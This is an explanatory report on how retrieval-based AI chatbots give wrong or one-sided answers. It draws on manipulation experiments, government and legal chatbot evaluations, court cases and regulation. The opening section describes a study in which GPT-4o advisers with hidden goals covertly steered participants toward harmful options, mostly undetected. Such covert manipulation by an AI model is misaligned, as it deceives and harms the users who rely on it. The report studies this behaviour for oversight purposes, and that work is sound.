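Readers could also notice when an adviser is pushing them toward a particular option. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested this with 233 people. Half the scenarios were about purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication, and half were about personal problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated all four from 1 to 10, talked with an adviser based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

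One adviser was neutral and was instructed to serve the participant. Another had a hidden goal, with 100 points for steering the participant to a particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the best one. A third had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics. All three received the participant's personality traits.

| Decision and adviser | Moved to a harmful option | Moved to the best option | Found the adviser helpful | Mentioned signs of a hidden motive |
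|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase, neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Purchase, hidden goal | 61.4% | 5.3% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Purchase, hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 78.9% | 28.9% |
| Personal, neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% | 87.1% | 2.5% |
| Personal, hidden goal | 42.3% | 11.7% | 86.4% | 8.1% |
| Personal, hidden goal and tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% | 75.6% | 9.7% |

(The abstract gives somewhat different figures for purchases, 35.8% with the neutral adviser and 62.3% with the hidden goal.)

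A later version of the abstract reports that the odds of a participant rating the promoted option above the best one were 5.24 to 7.96 times as high with a hidden-goal adviser as with the neutral adviser. The share of people misled rose by a smaller factor than the odds. In the personal scenarios, for example, harmful shifts rose from 12.8% to 42.3%, which is about a fivefold increase in odds but only 3.3 times the share.

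Jiang and colleagues summarize the finding as higher odds of "choosing" the inferior option, but participants gave ratings and bought nothing. The 2026 journal version accordingly has "preferences" in its title instead of "decision-making".

Most participants still found the hidden-goal advisers helpful, although the share was clearly lower when the adviser also had the list of tactics. The researchers didn't ask about hidden motives, so some participants may have had suspicions they never mentioned. Each of the six groups had only about 39 people, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

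Giving the adviser a list of tactics had little effect on how many people shifted to a harmful option. In the purchase scenarios, only 3.9% of responses from the adviser with the list used fabricated information, while far more used diversion or appealed to pleasant feelings. Checking each statement for accuracy would therefore have missed most of the steering.

### From the experiment to the workplace

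Participants in Sabour and colleagues' study could read descriptions of all four options, including the best one, and many still moved away from it. An employee whose system draws on a one-sided knowledge base may never see the best option. User satisfaction is also weak evidence of good advice, so an operator who monitors a system only through satisfaction scores could miss the problem.

The study doesn't show how often a workplace system misleads staff. Its advisers were explicitly instructed to steer people, while a system that repeats an old travel policy does so without any such instruction or persuasion. The products were invented, and the participants had nothing at stake and no colleagues to ask. Staff often know the subject and may see the consequences of a wrong answer within days. But the participants who grew suspicious had a sales pitch to react to, and a plain statement of an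 outdated rule gives readers less reason for suspicion.

Results also vary between models. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Akbulut and co-authors with 10,101 participants, which found that how often a model tries to manipulate people doesn't reliably predict how successful it is.

People make worse choices, as well as give worse ratings, when an AI system steers them toward a worse option. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of participants who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Human advisers paid to promote a fund had significantly less influence.

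The chatbot was just as influential when participants learned that a bank provided it and had an interest in their choice. This is a problem for operators who hope that disclosing one-sided advice will make it acceptable. In a University of Bayreuth press release (2026), Herweg argued that transparency about the use of AI is not enough, and that providers should be required to align their advice with customers' interests and monitor it. The experiment supports the first point more directly than the second, because it tested disclosure but not monitoring.

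### Who looks after the documents

If readers seldom catch a bad page, the job falls largely to the people who maintain it. For *Data Quality Challenges in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), Müller, Holstein and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners at two large IT service companies for an average of 45 minutes each. The interviewees were data scientists, cloud architects, consultants and a product manager who build RAG systems for clients in fields such as finance, health care and energy.

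The paper groups their problems by the four stages of a RAG system. Its abstract mentions 15 dimensions of data quality, while the body describes 26 challenges under ten headings.

| Stage | Headings in the paper | A problem that interviewees raised |
|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | Intrinsic, contextual, representational, accessibility, accountability | Nobody is clearly responsible for a document |
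| Data transformation | Semantic integration | Related information ends up in different chunks |
| Prompt and search | Interpretability, provenance | Outdated documents or embeddings stay in the system without a warning |
| Generation | Conversational style, credibility | The answer lacks information that the user needs |

Müller and colleagues put ownership under accountability, a heading they added to an older framework for data quality. They report that when a company hasn't made clear who maintains a document, oversight has gaps and corrections come late. The interviews suggest that in some organizations nobody clearly owns document quality, and they don't point to one department that usually does.

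Interviewees reported that even when a document has an owner, old text may stay in the search index after someone updates the original file. The owner checks the file, sees the right rule and reasonably concludes that the work is done. Müller and colleagues argue that traditional ways of managing data don't cover this case, because the owner can't see which stored version the system used for an answer.

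Interviewees also described document collections that were incomplete or one-sided. One consultant warned that merging documents from several business units can leave some units overrepresented. Another gave the example of a company that expands worldwide but has no contracts from the Middle East in its collection.

The researchers coded 73 challenges in data extraction and between 15 and 24 in each later stage. They conclude that organizations should focus on quality early in the process. The advice is sensible, but the counts reflect how many difficulties the interviewees described, not how many wrong answers each stage causes. A rare problem that is easy to describe can produce as many codes as one that occurs every day. The interviewees were builders who see a client's documents during a project, so they may know little about how staff maintain them years later.

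Brehme, Dornauer and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry*, held interviews on how companies use these systems. Most of the systems were still prototypes, preparing the data was a major challenge, and companies relied mainly on people to evaluate the answers. Interviewees also reported trouble with pages that closely resemble one another, such as product pages. A prototype's documents are usually recent, so these interviews likely understate problems with aging ones. Human evaluators will catch an outdated answer only if they know the current rule.

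These interviews don't show whether staff continue to correct documents once an AI system answers from them. Corrections could plausibly fall because fewer people would read the documents themselves. Suppose 500 employees used to read a policy page each month, and each had a 1% chance of reporting an error in it. The chance of at least one report that month would be 99%. If the employees now ask the AI system and only 50 of them open the page, the chance drops to 39%.

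The numbers are invented, except for the one in ten, which is close to the rate at which participants in Ding and colleagues' study checked citations. Employees may also recognize a wrong answer without opening the page, and a simple button for reporting it could bring in more corrections than before. But their reports will help only if someone can trace the answer to the right document and has the authority to change that document. A field study could count corrections to the same pages before and after an organization introduces its system.

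### Statistics without a source

Blogs about RAG often give precise figures for how fast these systems go out of date. According to tianpan.co's *The Knowledge Half-Life Problem* (2026), 73% of organizations report that accuracy falls within 90 days because of outdated knowledge. The post doesn't name a survey, sample or date, and the links listed at the end are mostly to other blogs. A search for the original survey found none, though one may exist.

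*Seven temporal blind spots breaking enterprise rag systems* (2026) also reports a figure of 73%, but as the share of users who expect answers within six hours on urgent matters. It credits the blog ragaboutit.com, which the tianpan.co post also links to. Bloggers may have changed the figure's meaning as they copied it, or the match may be a coincidence.

Another figure changed within a single blog. In April 2026, tianpan.co (2026) cited unnamed "studies" as finding that 60% of the projects that fail after a successful trial fail because they can't keep their data up to date. In May, the blog said that 60% of all company deployments fail at scale because nobody maintained the knowledge base. If 20 of 100 projects fail after a successful trial, the April version implies that outdated data caused 12 failures, and the May version implies 60.

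A third claim is that systems lose about a third of their accuracy in 90 days. Wyrdwerk Wiki's *knowledge base decay* marks it as "confirmed" but gives the source only as "Nebula". The blog post *Data Freshness Rot* describes a system that gets about a third of questions wrong after three months, but it presents this as a typical story and gives no data. Repetition across such blogs adds little evidence, just as extra copies of a single policy page would.

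Atlan's *RAG Accuracy Problems* gives an accuracy of 45% to 60% for systems using "ungoverned" data and advertises a fivefold improvement in customers' systems. Atlan sells data management software, so it gains if readers believe that unmanaged data is the main problem. The figures could still be right, but an operator should find out which questions and systems they come from before using them to plan a budget.

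Even a genuine survey with the 73% result would be weak evidence of how many answers are wrong, because it would count a company that lost one percentage point of accuracy the same as one that lost 30. Many respondents would be reporting impressions, since a company has to measure its accuracy to know that it fell, and investigate further to know that the cause was old documents and not, say, harder questions. Such a survey can show what managers worry about and what they believe causes their problems.

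Measuring the decline itself would require asking the same system the same questions at launch and again after 90 days, and updating the list of right answers in between. Without that update, a system that still gave the 30-day refund period would keep its full score.

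## Reports from systems in use

Some organizations have checked real answers from deployed systems. The UK government has done this for a chatbot that answers the public's questions from official guidance, auditors have examined a similar one in New York, and lawyers have scored tools that search legal databases. These evaluations are stronger evidence than single incidents because they also count correct answers. They are less useful for explaining errors because they rarely trace a wrong answer back to the passages the model received.

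### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK is the British government's main website, and GOV.UK Chat is a RAG system that answers questions from the guidance published there. The Government Digital Service, which runs the site, built the first prototype in July 2023 and invited 1,000 people to an early pilot (Government Digital Service, 2024). At each stage, experts assessed both the answers and the retrieved pages, which helps to show whether an error came from retrieving the wrong page or misusing the right one.

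Two public pilots followed, one on the web and one in a phone app. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) gives their size.

| | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions asked | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Answers reviewed for quality | 1,084 | 1,338 |
| Survey responses | 576 | 45 |

The accuracy score rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest. The service credits the increase to its data scientists and to better underlying models. Subject experts and automated tools assessed the answers. If the 90% comes from the 1,338 answers in the app pilot, the sampling error is less than two percentage points either way.

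The definition of accuracy matters more than the sample size. Assessors pass an answer only if it meets all the standards for published GOV.UK content, and the answers they fail often address only part of the question. Much of the remaining 10% may therefore be incomplete rather than false. An incomplete answer can still cause harm, for example by listing the conditions for a benefit but leaving out the one the reader doesn't meet.

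In the web pilot, the chatbot sometimes gave no answer because of how a user had phrased the question, so the service had it ask for clarification. It now answers 88% of questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure applies to the answers it gives, about 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate answer, 9% get an inaccurate one and 12% get none.

In a survey of app users, 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. With 45 responses, that is 33 and 29 people.

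The service opened the chatbot to all users of the GOV.UK app on March 26, 2026, without publicity, and launched it officially on May 14. By then, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and its performance matched that in the recent pilot. Trendall (2026) reported in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* that the app had 563,000 registered users that month, so about one in 70 had tried the chatbot. At the launch, a version for the website was still being planned.

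### Accuracy measured against the same documents

The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria for judging answers, including groundedness and factual accuracy. Groundedness requires an answer to follow the retrieved pages strictly. For factual accuracy, assessors must check every fact against GOV.UK sources, which can also reveal that the retriever missed the right page.

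Both criteria use GOV.UK as the standard, so an answer that repeats an outdated page could pass both. Experts from several departments helped to assess the answers and might notice the error, but the criteria don't require anyone to check beyond the website. The 90% therefore measures how well the system finds and conveys the guidance, not how often the guidance is wrong.

The service tries to keep outdated pages out of its answers. Its software filters pages by their metadata to favor authoritative and current ones, and a second ranking step gives more weight to certain types of document. Each chunk of text keeps the headings above it, which lowers the risk of separating a rule from the section it belongs to. The service doesn't report how many errors still come from old pages, failed searches or the model.

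When GOV.UK has no complete answer, the chatbot gives a partial one and points to the most relevant page. This is sensible, but if assessors fail these answers for being incomplete, some of the 10% comes from gaps in the guidance.

*The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes an independent test by its publisher, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which provides tax guidance for the British public. In May 2026, LITRG asked the chatbot a series of common tax questions, including whether someone with £5,000 in bank interest has to file a tax return. The chatbot correctly explained that the threshold for savings income is £10,000 and added that other factors could still require a return.

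It did worse when asked about giving a house to a sister. It said no capital gains tax would arise, although the tax rules generally treat such a gift as a sale at market value. The mistake could have come from a failed search, a misread page or a page on gifts that didn't cover this case, and LITRG doesn't say which.

LITRG also asked whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to pay back a winter heating payment. The chatbot began by confidently answering no, which is right only if the person's total taxable income is below £35,000. The question mentioned only the pension. The chatbot then suggested checking the threshold and linked to the correct guidance. The error came from how the model used the documents, which were accurate.

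LITRG's results suggested that accuracy on tax questions was below 90%, but LITRG tested fewer questions than the government did and published no accuracy rate. Tax may also be harder than the average topic, because many answers depend on facts the user hasn't mentioned.

### Legal research tools

Legal databases are a hard test for RAG because they keep old law alongside current law. In 2024, Varun Magesh and co-authors at Stanford University tested commercial tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on about 200 questions and found hallucination rates between 17% and 33%. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. In one example, a tool described the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current, although the Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. The test came from a real decision, so this error fits the pattern of an outdated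 document.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) is a newer evaluation of such tools. It had 200 questions about US law, one of which the company later dropped. In July 2025, three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT answered the questions, as did lawyers working without generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each answer without knowing who or what had produced it. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity and presentation 10%.

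The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the legal products averaged 80%, the same as ChatGPT. Evaluators could give partial credit, so an 80% score doesn't mean that one answer in five was wrong. The lawyers tended to write shorter answers, and they lost points when the reference answer contained more.

The legal products' main advantage over ChatGPT was in their sources, on which they scored six points higher on average. ChatGPT did better on sources in only one category, questions that required the most recent guidance. Vals AI notes that ChatGPT searches the web by default, while legal products often search only their own databases. A closed collection can therefore improve citations in general but be a handicap when the law has just changed. Readers can't tell from the scores which documents any of the databases lacked.

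Midpage and ChatGPT each reported eight times that they couldn't find the right documents, and Alexi did so twice. ChatGPT often then answered from what it had learned in training, which earned it some points.

The products also had trouble combining sources. Most did worse on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, where average scores were 14 points lower. For a question about all 50 states, Alexi gave an incomplete summary from a secondary source instead of looking up each state's law.

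The two studies do not establish a trend. Vals AI let vendors withdraw before publication, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing. Vendors that expect poor results have a reason to stay out, so the published scores may be higher than those of the whole market. At least one participant is also a Vals AI customer. Vals AI tested the products in mid-2025, so the scores predate several generations of models.

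### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in the fall of 2023 to help business owners with city rules. THE CITY (2024) reported that a press release had promised trusted information from more than 2,000 of the city's web pages for businesses. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI service.

Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY, two news organizations, tested New York City's chatbot in 2024. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts that it gave answers that would have led businesses to break the law. It suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage and stated that a shop could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids.

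The answer about cash would have been right before 2020, so an outdated page is one possible cause. The model could also have learned the older rule in training, or relied on what is normal in most other cities. The reporting shows that the answers were wrong, but not what the chatbot had retrieved.

Eric Adams, the mayor at the time, said the city would find and fix the problems. The city improved some answers and added a warning not to treat them as legal or professional advice. It also appeared to limit the questions the chatbot would answer.

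City auditors later examined the whole MyCity program. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) includes their findings and the agency's replies. The two sides drew very different conclusions about the chatbot from the summer of 2025.

| Measure | Result | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, as the agency calculated it | Over 95% | Prompts in a "recorded" category |
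| Accuracy, as the auditors recalculated it | 84.8% to 92.7% | All questions asked in August |
| Negative feedback, as the auditors counted it | 71.4% | 70 users who rated an answer |
| Negative feedback, as the agency counted it | About 2.25% | All responses |
| No answer given | 23 of 48 | Questions that the chatbot should have answered |

The auditors' figure of 71% and the agency's figure of about 2% could come from much the same complaints. In July and August, users asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. Dividing 50 by 70 gives 71%, but this assumes that the people who gave ratings were typical, and annoyed users may be more likely to rate an answer. Dividing 50 by 2,200 gives about 2%, but as the auditors pointed out, this counts everyone who didn't respond as satisfied. Neither figure is an error rate, and the 23 unanswered questions among the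 48 can't be used to calculate one either if the agency chose those 48 because something had gone wrong with them.

The agency also left out of its accuracy figures answers that it had classed as having "room for improvement". Its reports for August recorded no inconsistent answers, but the auditors easily found some. When they asked how a business should dispose of its trash, the chatbot replied that it had no information. They asked again in the same words, and it gave a detailed answer. Changing the word order of a question about summer camps also turned a useless reply into a detailed one, and writing "NYC" instead of "nyc" could do the same.

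A missing document can't explain these failures, since the chatbot had an answer to the trash and camp questions. A more likely cause is the retriever, or whatever software decides whether a question is within scope. The auditors suggested that the agency was still updating the chatbot's data. That might explain differences from one week to the next, but it less naturally explains why a question failed in one wording and succeeded in another. The agency's explanation was that generative AI isn't always consistent.

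In January 2026, Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and listed its cost, about half a million dollars, among possible budget savings. The city had taken the chatbot down by February 4.

The auditors' range of 84.8% to 92.7% includes the 90% that the British government reported as a success. The two governments defined accuracy differently, so the chatbots may not have performed equally well. Still, the British government cited its figure as grounds for a wider release, while the other government closed a system whose recalculated score was similar. An overall accuracy rate is of little use without knowing which questions were asked and how serious the worst mistakes were.

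### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known case about a company chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. According to the decision, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022, and Moffatt visited the airline's website that day to book a flight. Air Canada offered lower fares to people traveling because of a death in the family. Its chatbot replied that a customer who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

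The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to another page on the same website, which said the policy didn't cover requests made after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the refund within a week, but the airline refused it. In February 2023, one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

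Air Canada argued that Moffatt hadn't followed the right procedure, that the correct rule was available on the linked page, and that the company wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. It also relied on the terms of its fares but didn't supply them. The tribunal found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. It said customers had no reason to know that one part of the website was more reliable than another. It ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

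The tribunal record shows that Air Canada's chatbot contradicted another part of the company's website. It doesn't show why, because Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The chatbot's reply may have been stored text written under an older policy, a drafting mistake, or an error by software that composed its own sentences.

The airline chatbot's answer may not have been a language model's hallucination, because the conversation took place more than two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many company chatbots still used scripted replies. The airline's promise to update the chatbot is consistent with a stored reply, though a company might say the same about any system. The case is therefore weak evidence about RAG, but better evidence of what can happen when an organization keeps the same rule in two places and nobody compares them.

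### When the official text changes

An institution can also change the text on purpose. In November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism, which had stated that vaccines do not cause autism. The new version described that statement as not based on evidence, although large studies have found no link.

A RAG system limited to the agency's pages would very likely repeat the new text once its index was updated, because models in experiments readily follow a lone document. A scoring rule like the one for GOV.UK Chat would also count the answer as accurate, since it would match the official source. The answers of a general chatbot that searches the web might change less, because it would also find medical organizations and news reports that dispute the new wording.

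The rewritten page alone can't confirm these predictions. A proper test would need answers to the same questions from before and after the change, along with the passages the system retrieved each time. Without the passages, a new model or a new instruction could equally explain a changed answer.

The US government site America.gov launched a chatbot on September 29, 2026, to make federal information easier to find, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). At first, the chatbot contradicted some of President Trump's false claims, including his claim that he won the 2020 election. Within about two days, it had stopped answering certain political questions, including questions about past elections, though it still rejected other claims by the president.

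The change in behavior is documented, but some people's suspicion that the administration had interfered is speculation, as is any claim that the documents were changed. If somebody had replaced the documents on the 2020 election, the system would probably have given a different answer instead of refusing. A refusal limited to certain topics looks more like the result of a new instruction or a filter. Operators also add filters like this for ordinary reasons, such as keeping a government service out of political arguments.

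### Failures that stay private

Published cases can't show how often these systems fail, because nobody knows how many conversations took place or how many other mistakes customers accepted. Air Canada's chatbot may have given the same wrong answer to thousands of people or to very few. The tribunal had to decide only whether the chatbot had misled Moffatt.

The case might also have left no public record if Moffatt had accepted the $200 coupon Air Canada offered, or had not kept a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. Many people wouldn't think to take one. LITRG now advises users of GOV.UK Chat to take screenshots of its answers.

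Systems for employees are even harder to study. Journalists could question the MyCity chatbot because it was open to everyone, and the city's comptroller had the authority to demand the agency's reports. Outsiders can't question a bank's internal assistant or demand reports about it. If the assistant gives staff an expired lending rule, the bank may correct the page and the affected loans without telling anyone. The public record therefore covers mostly government services and consumer companies, although many systems that depend on private documents are internal.

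Even when a failure becomes public, people tend to infer its cause from the kind of mistake. This is unreliable, because a system can give an outdated answer even when its knowledge base is current. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes an experiment in which Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading consumer chatbots every day for ten weeks. In the 22 questions it analyzed by hand, chatbots sometimes presented old information as current, missed a policy change, or applied the rules of one part of the UK to the whole country. These chatbots weren't limited to one organization's documents, so they could have picked up such errors from training or from a web page.

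### Comparison with the experiments

Several of these reports fit the laboratory results. MyCity's answers changed with the wording of the question, much as search in the experiments found far fewer documents when a question described its subject indirectly. The closed legal databases did relatively badly on the newest guidance, as one would expect from the tests with a stale index. In the Air Canada case, a link to the right page didn't prevent the error, which fits the finding that people seldom check citations.

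In the controlled tests, most models were more likely to answer when the key fact was missing than to abstain when it was present. The two government chatbots, however, often abstained when they had the information to answer. GOV.UK Chat left 12% of in-scope questions unanswered, and MyCity turned away questions about trash collection and business licenses. This is probably partly because deployed systems have filters and routing software around the model, which operators tend to tighten after an embarrassing answer. A laboratory test of the model alone would miss refusals caused by this software.

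Outdated passages caused many wrong answers in experiments, but nobody has established that an outdated, missing or one-sided document caused the errors in any of the chatbot cases here. Such documents may be less common in practice than in experiments, where researchers put them in deliberately. They may also cause many errors that nobody traces. The available evaluations can't settle this, because GOV.UK Chat's assessors check answers against GOV.UK itself, and the auditors in New York saw the chatbot's replies without the pages behind them.

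## Who checks the knowledge base, and how

People who evaluate deployed systems rarely trace a wrong answer back to a page in the knowledge base. The operator is better placed to do this, but few laws or standards clearly require it. Several that seem to apply cover only training data or only personal data.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets its strictest data rules for high-risk systems. Article 10 covers the data that developers use to train, validate and test them. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines training data as data used to fit a system's "learnable parameters", meaning the model's weights. Adding a refund page to a search index changes no weights, so the page isn't training data. Testing data must also meet Article 10's standards, but a company could test a system on carefully chosen examples and then connect it to a neglected collection of documents.

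Article 26(4) is a better fit. It applies to deployers, the Act's term for organizations that use an AI system under their own authority. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer that controls the input data of a high-risk system must ensure that the data is "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose.

The Act's definition of input data can be read to include a knowledge base. It covers data "provided to or directly acquired by" a system, on the basis of which the system produces an output. Retrieved passages fit this wording well, since the software fetches them and the model writes its answer from them. It would also be odd to exclude the text that determines most of the answer. A lawyer could still object that the knowledge base is a component of the system, which would leave only the customer's question as input.

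Pages that the retriever never picks are a harder case because no output is based on them, and missing pages aren't data at all. The word "representative" in Article 26(4) may help here, because a collection can be unrepresentative if it leaves things out. On that reading, a one-sided knowledge base could breach the article even if every page were accurate.

The duty in Article 26(4) is still weaker than the one for training data, which must also be complete and free of errors as far as possible. A lapsed refund page arguably isn't relevant to a question about today's refunds, but the wording leaves this open. The Commission may settle this question in guidelines. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, added Article 26 to the subjects those guidelines must cover.

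Most company chatbots are outside these rules. The law firm Arthur Cox lists education, employment, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services among the main high-risk areas. A shop's refund assistant isn't in any of these areas, but a system that helps decide who gets a welfare benefit could be.

The amending regulation also postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for the areas on that list, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A system already in use by then comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Replacing pages in a knowledge base probably doesn't change the system's design. A high-risk assistant that a private company launches in early 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years while its documents go out of date.

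Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor their high-risk systems and keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. These logs would help an investigator only if they record which passages the model received. Six months is short for investigating errors in a page that staff consult once a year.

### Data protection, standards and records

The DSK, the joint body of Germany's data protection authorities, published guidance on RAG for companies and public authorities in October 2025. The guidance, *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), warns that incomplete or outdated documents lead to incorrect outputs. The organization responsible must therefore regularly check that its documents are of good quality, current and complete.

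The DSK's recommendation covers outdated documents and coverage gaps almost exactly, but it rests on the accuracy principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which concerns personal data. The principle would apply to personnel files or customer records, but not to a refund policy that names nobody. The DSK also doesn't define "regularly". It suggests instructing the system to answer only from the referenced sources, which makes the check more important, since models given that instruction usually repeat what a wrong document says.

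The 2024 *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends verifying that RAG data is grounded, checking the sources and citations in a system's answers, and reassessing a model's risks after adding retrieval. The profile therefore covers retrieved documents, but it is voluntary, and "grounded" is too vague for an auditor to determine whether an expired policy passes.

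ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI systems, has controls for data quality and provenance. They cover data used to operate a system as well as data used to develop it, so they apply to a knowledge base. Each organization sets its own quality requirements. If the shop's requirements include a review date for every page, an auditor can check for one. The refund page could still be wrong after the shop is certified, because the certificate shows only that its management process meets the standard.

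US bank regulators have left these systems out of their main guidance on models. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced guidance from 2011 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which sets no enforceable standards. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Even without that exclusion, the guidance would be hard to apply to a RAG system, because it defines a model as a method for turning input data into quantitative estimates.

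Banks still aren't free to neglect their assistants, because the general expectations for risk management and governance apply to generative AI too, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out. *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, in The Financial Express, reports that the regulators also planned to ask for information on how banks use such systems. Such a request gathers views before the agencies decide whether to act, and imposes no new rules.

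Rules on records management apply to these documents, but they are mostly meant to preserve records, not to keep their contents up to date. ISO 15489, the general standard, is about keeping records authentic, reliable, intact and usable. Public-records laws determine how long an agency must keep them. An exact copy of a refund policy from 2019 is a good record even though it is a bad source for today's answers. Operators who delete old versions to improve their search results could break these rules if they keep no copy elsewhere.

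Document-control rules in some industries come closer to what a knowledge base needs. ISO 13485, the quality standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to prevent the unintended use of obsolete documents. US regulators made the standard part of their rules in February 2026. If a manufacturer's AI system still answered from a cancelled sterilization procedure, the manufacturer would struggle to argue that it had met this requirement.

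For the washing machine warranty, ordinary consumer law may be more useful than any rule about AI. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a trader misleads customers if it leaves out important information they need for an informed decision and the omission is likely to change what they decide. The rule applies equally to salespeople, leaflets and chatbots. Air Canada likewise had to compensate a customer under ordinary negligence law. But these rules only help if somebody notices the omission and complains.

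### What model developers allow operators to do

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models describe how each company wants its models to treat operators' instructions. Both let an operator limit a model to certain topics. The shop can have its assistant discuss only washing machines and decline questions about politics or other shops.

Both also let operators keep some information private, such as the text of their instructions. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should still tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why, so they can look elsewhere. For example, if a customer asks about her legal rights, Claude should at least tell her that it won't discuss them.

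The rules on deception are stricter. Anthropic allows operators to restrict Claude's help but not to turn Claude against the users it is talking to. It counts false impressions created through technically true statements or selective framing as deception. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly treats deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding of the truth as misleading. Developers can partly adjust this default, for example by giving the assistant a fictional persona.

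An instruction to tell customers that they have no right to free repairs would conflict with both sets of rules. The experiments with hidden business goals showed that models don't always follow their developers' rules, but a model could at least refuse such an instruction.

If the shop instead deletes the page on free repairs, there is no such instruction. The deception happened when somebody chose the documents, and the model can't enforce a rule against a choice it has no information about.

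A model can give dates, point out disagreements between pages, and state that its answer comes only from the shop's own documents. It may also have learned about customers' legal right to free repairs in training. An instruction to use only the documents discourages it from mentioning that right, so operators who want this safeguard should make an exception for customers' legal rights and safety.

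Operators also agree by contract to follow the developers' usage policies. But a developer usually doesn't audit its operators' documents, and would have to know each operator's business to notice a missing page.

### Who could do the checking

The Federal Reserve guidance's idea of "effective challenge" works well for a knowledge base, although the guidance may exclude generative AI. Effective challenge is critical analysis by people who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough influence to get things changed. An auditor of documents also needs access to material the organization removed or never added.

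| Auditor | Access | Knowledge of the subject | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document owner | Own pages, but often not the search index | Usually the best | Low |
| Internal audit | Can usually demand files and logs from any department | General, so needs help from specialists | Moderate |
| Software vendor | Index and retriever, sometimes the documents | Good on the software, poor on the policies | Low, since it sells the product |
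| Regulator | Potentially everything, but only within its legal powers | Good on the law, variable on the business | High |
| Outside tester | Usually only the answers | Can be excellent in a narrow field | High, unless the operator pays |

A document's owner is the natural person to check whether it is right. The owner of a refund policy page, for example, may have attended the meeting where the refund period was changed. But she also wrote the old page, and admitting that it misled customers for six months could embarrass her. Owners are a poor choice for judging whether a collection of documents is one-sided, particularly if they selected the documents.

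Internal auditors can look across departments and ask for deleted files. The Federal Reserve recommends that they evaluate whether a model has been tested rigorously, generally without repeating the tests themselves. For a knowledge base, this would mean checking that owners review their pages, and redoing a small sample of the reviews to see whether they are any good. Internal auditors work for the organization, so they may be reluctant to report problems with a selection of documents that its senior managers approved.

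A vendor can find out why the retriever missed a page, which the documents' owner usually can't, but the vendor can't tell from the software whether the current refund period is 30 or 60 days. Vendors may also treat their code, data and methods as trade secrets, which limits what their customers can check.

The European Union's amending regulation lets officials of the EU's AI Office enter business premises, copy data, order a company to explain its AI systems and appoint outside auditors. These powers cover AI built into very large online platforms and, with some exceptions, systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. A shop that runs its assistant on another company's model would normally come under a national authority. Even a well-staffed authority could inspect only a few knowledge bases, so it will probably look at one only after a complaint or an incident.

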